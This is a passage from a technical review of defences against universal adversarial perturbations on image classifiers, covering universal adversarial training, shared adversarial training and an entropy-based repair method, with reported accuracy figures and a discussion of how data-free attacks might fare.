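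The bound applies only to the scattering layers, so the learned layers can still amplify whatever reaches them. It also limits the absolute size of the change. The averaging shrinks parts of the photograph too, so the noise may not become weaker relative to the photograph.

All of these tests were black-box, because Mopuri and colleagues considered the gradient of the scattering transform too difficult to use. The transform consists of convolutions, absolute values and averages, so it has a gradient almost everywhere. An attacker with the network's weights could therefore run GD-UAP on it, and the rates above don't measure that worst case.

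### Training against a moving target

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had tried fine-tuning a network on images carrying precomputed universal perturbations. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, this helped only marginally, probably because the network learned to resist those particular patterns. Universal adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced, changes the perturbation throughout training. It looks for weights $w$ that solve

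$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(w,\, x_i+\delta)$$

where $\ell$ is the usual training loss for image $x_i$, and $\epsilon$ is the budget. For each small batch of images, the algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss, then adjusts $\delta$ to raise it and clips it to the budget. It carries $\delta$ over to the next batch instead of computing a new one from scratch, so training takes only about twice as long as usual. A cheaper version updates both at once and adds almost no time.

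Shafahi and colleagues trained AlexNet on ILSVRC at a budget of 10, then computed new universal perturbations against the trained network. The table gives the share of images that the network classified correctly.

| Training | Clean images | Under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Universal adversarial training | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Cheaper version | 48.4% | 28.3% |

The defence lowers accuracy on clean images by seven points and raises it under attack by 38. On ResNet-101, accuracy under attack rose from 7.23% to 74.43%. These results are stronger evidence than the filter tests because the attacker had the defended network's weights and real images. A data-free attacker chooses from the same set of patterns within the budget but knows less about which one to pick, so GD-UAP is unlikely to do much better. However, the test doesn't include a data-free attack.

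The protection is specific to universal perturbations. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way classified 91.8% of images correctly under universal attack, but only 17.21% when the attacker computed new noise for each image.

*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) extends this kind of defence to semantic segmentation. The method trains a model to minimise an upper bound on the loss that a universal perturbation can cause. Compared with standard adversarial training, which makes new noise for each image, it was more robust on high-resolution images at the same accuracy on clean images. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, it needs about 20 times as much computation as ordinary training.

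Lee and colleagues tested PSP-UAP, their data-free perturbation, on two Inception-type classifiers that had trained on adversarial examples from several other networks. The version computed on ResNet-152 fooled them on 19.8% and 13.1% of images, compared with 17.0% and 11.5% for TRM-UAP. Random noise changes 8% to 13% of labels on the older classifiers, so little of the attack may have survived. Lee and colleagues don't report the same perturbation's fooling rate on ordinary versions of the two classifiers, so it is uncertain how much the adversarial training weakened it. The version computed on ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary Inception-v3 on 42.32% of images, which suggests that the training had a large effect.

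### Repairing a trained network

Adversarial training usually starts from scratch and needs the full training set. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, describe a repair for a finished network that uses at most 5% of the training images. They found that a universal perturbation concentrates a deep layer's activity in a few units, and they measure this with entropy:

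$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of unit $k$ after a softmax over the layer's activations. Four units with equal activations give an entropy of 1.39, while activations of 5, 0, 0 and 0 give 0.12. The repair changes clean images within the budget to lower the entropy in a deep layer, then fine-tunes the network to label both the changed and the clean images correctly. It never computes a universal perturbation, so it isn't fitted to any one method of generating them.

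Sun and colleagues tested the repair on seven networks with targeted perturbations. The perturbations' success rate fell from 79.4% to 2.8% on average, and accuracy on perturbed images rose from 12.6% to 69.3%. Clean accuracy fell by about two points overall, three on GoogLeNet and four on VGG-19. Two alternatives achieved higher accuracy on perturbed images but lowered clean accuracy more. The adversarial training method TRADES reached 81.6% on perturbed images and lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. DensePure, which repeatedly removes noise from the image before classification, reached 80.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 12 points.

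The attackers in the main tests had clean images, and the perturbations appear to date from before the repair, so the results provide little evidence of how the repair would hold up against a data-free attacker who has the repaired network. It is hard to predict how GD-UAP would fare. Its L2 norm objective favours a few strongly firing units, which should lower the entropy and so resemble what the repair trains against. But GD-UAP perturbations dominate the last layers less than perturbations made from images do, and the repair measures entropy in those layers.

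Sun and colleagues also tested two defences that limit the size of a network's feature vectors. Against them, targeted perturbations still succeeded 55.9% and 62.3% of the time. A limit on feature size might work better against GD-UAP, because its loss rewards large activations.
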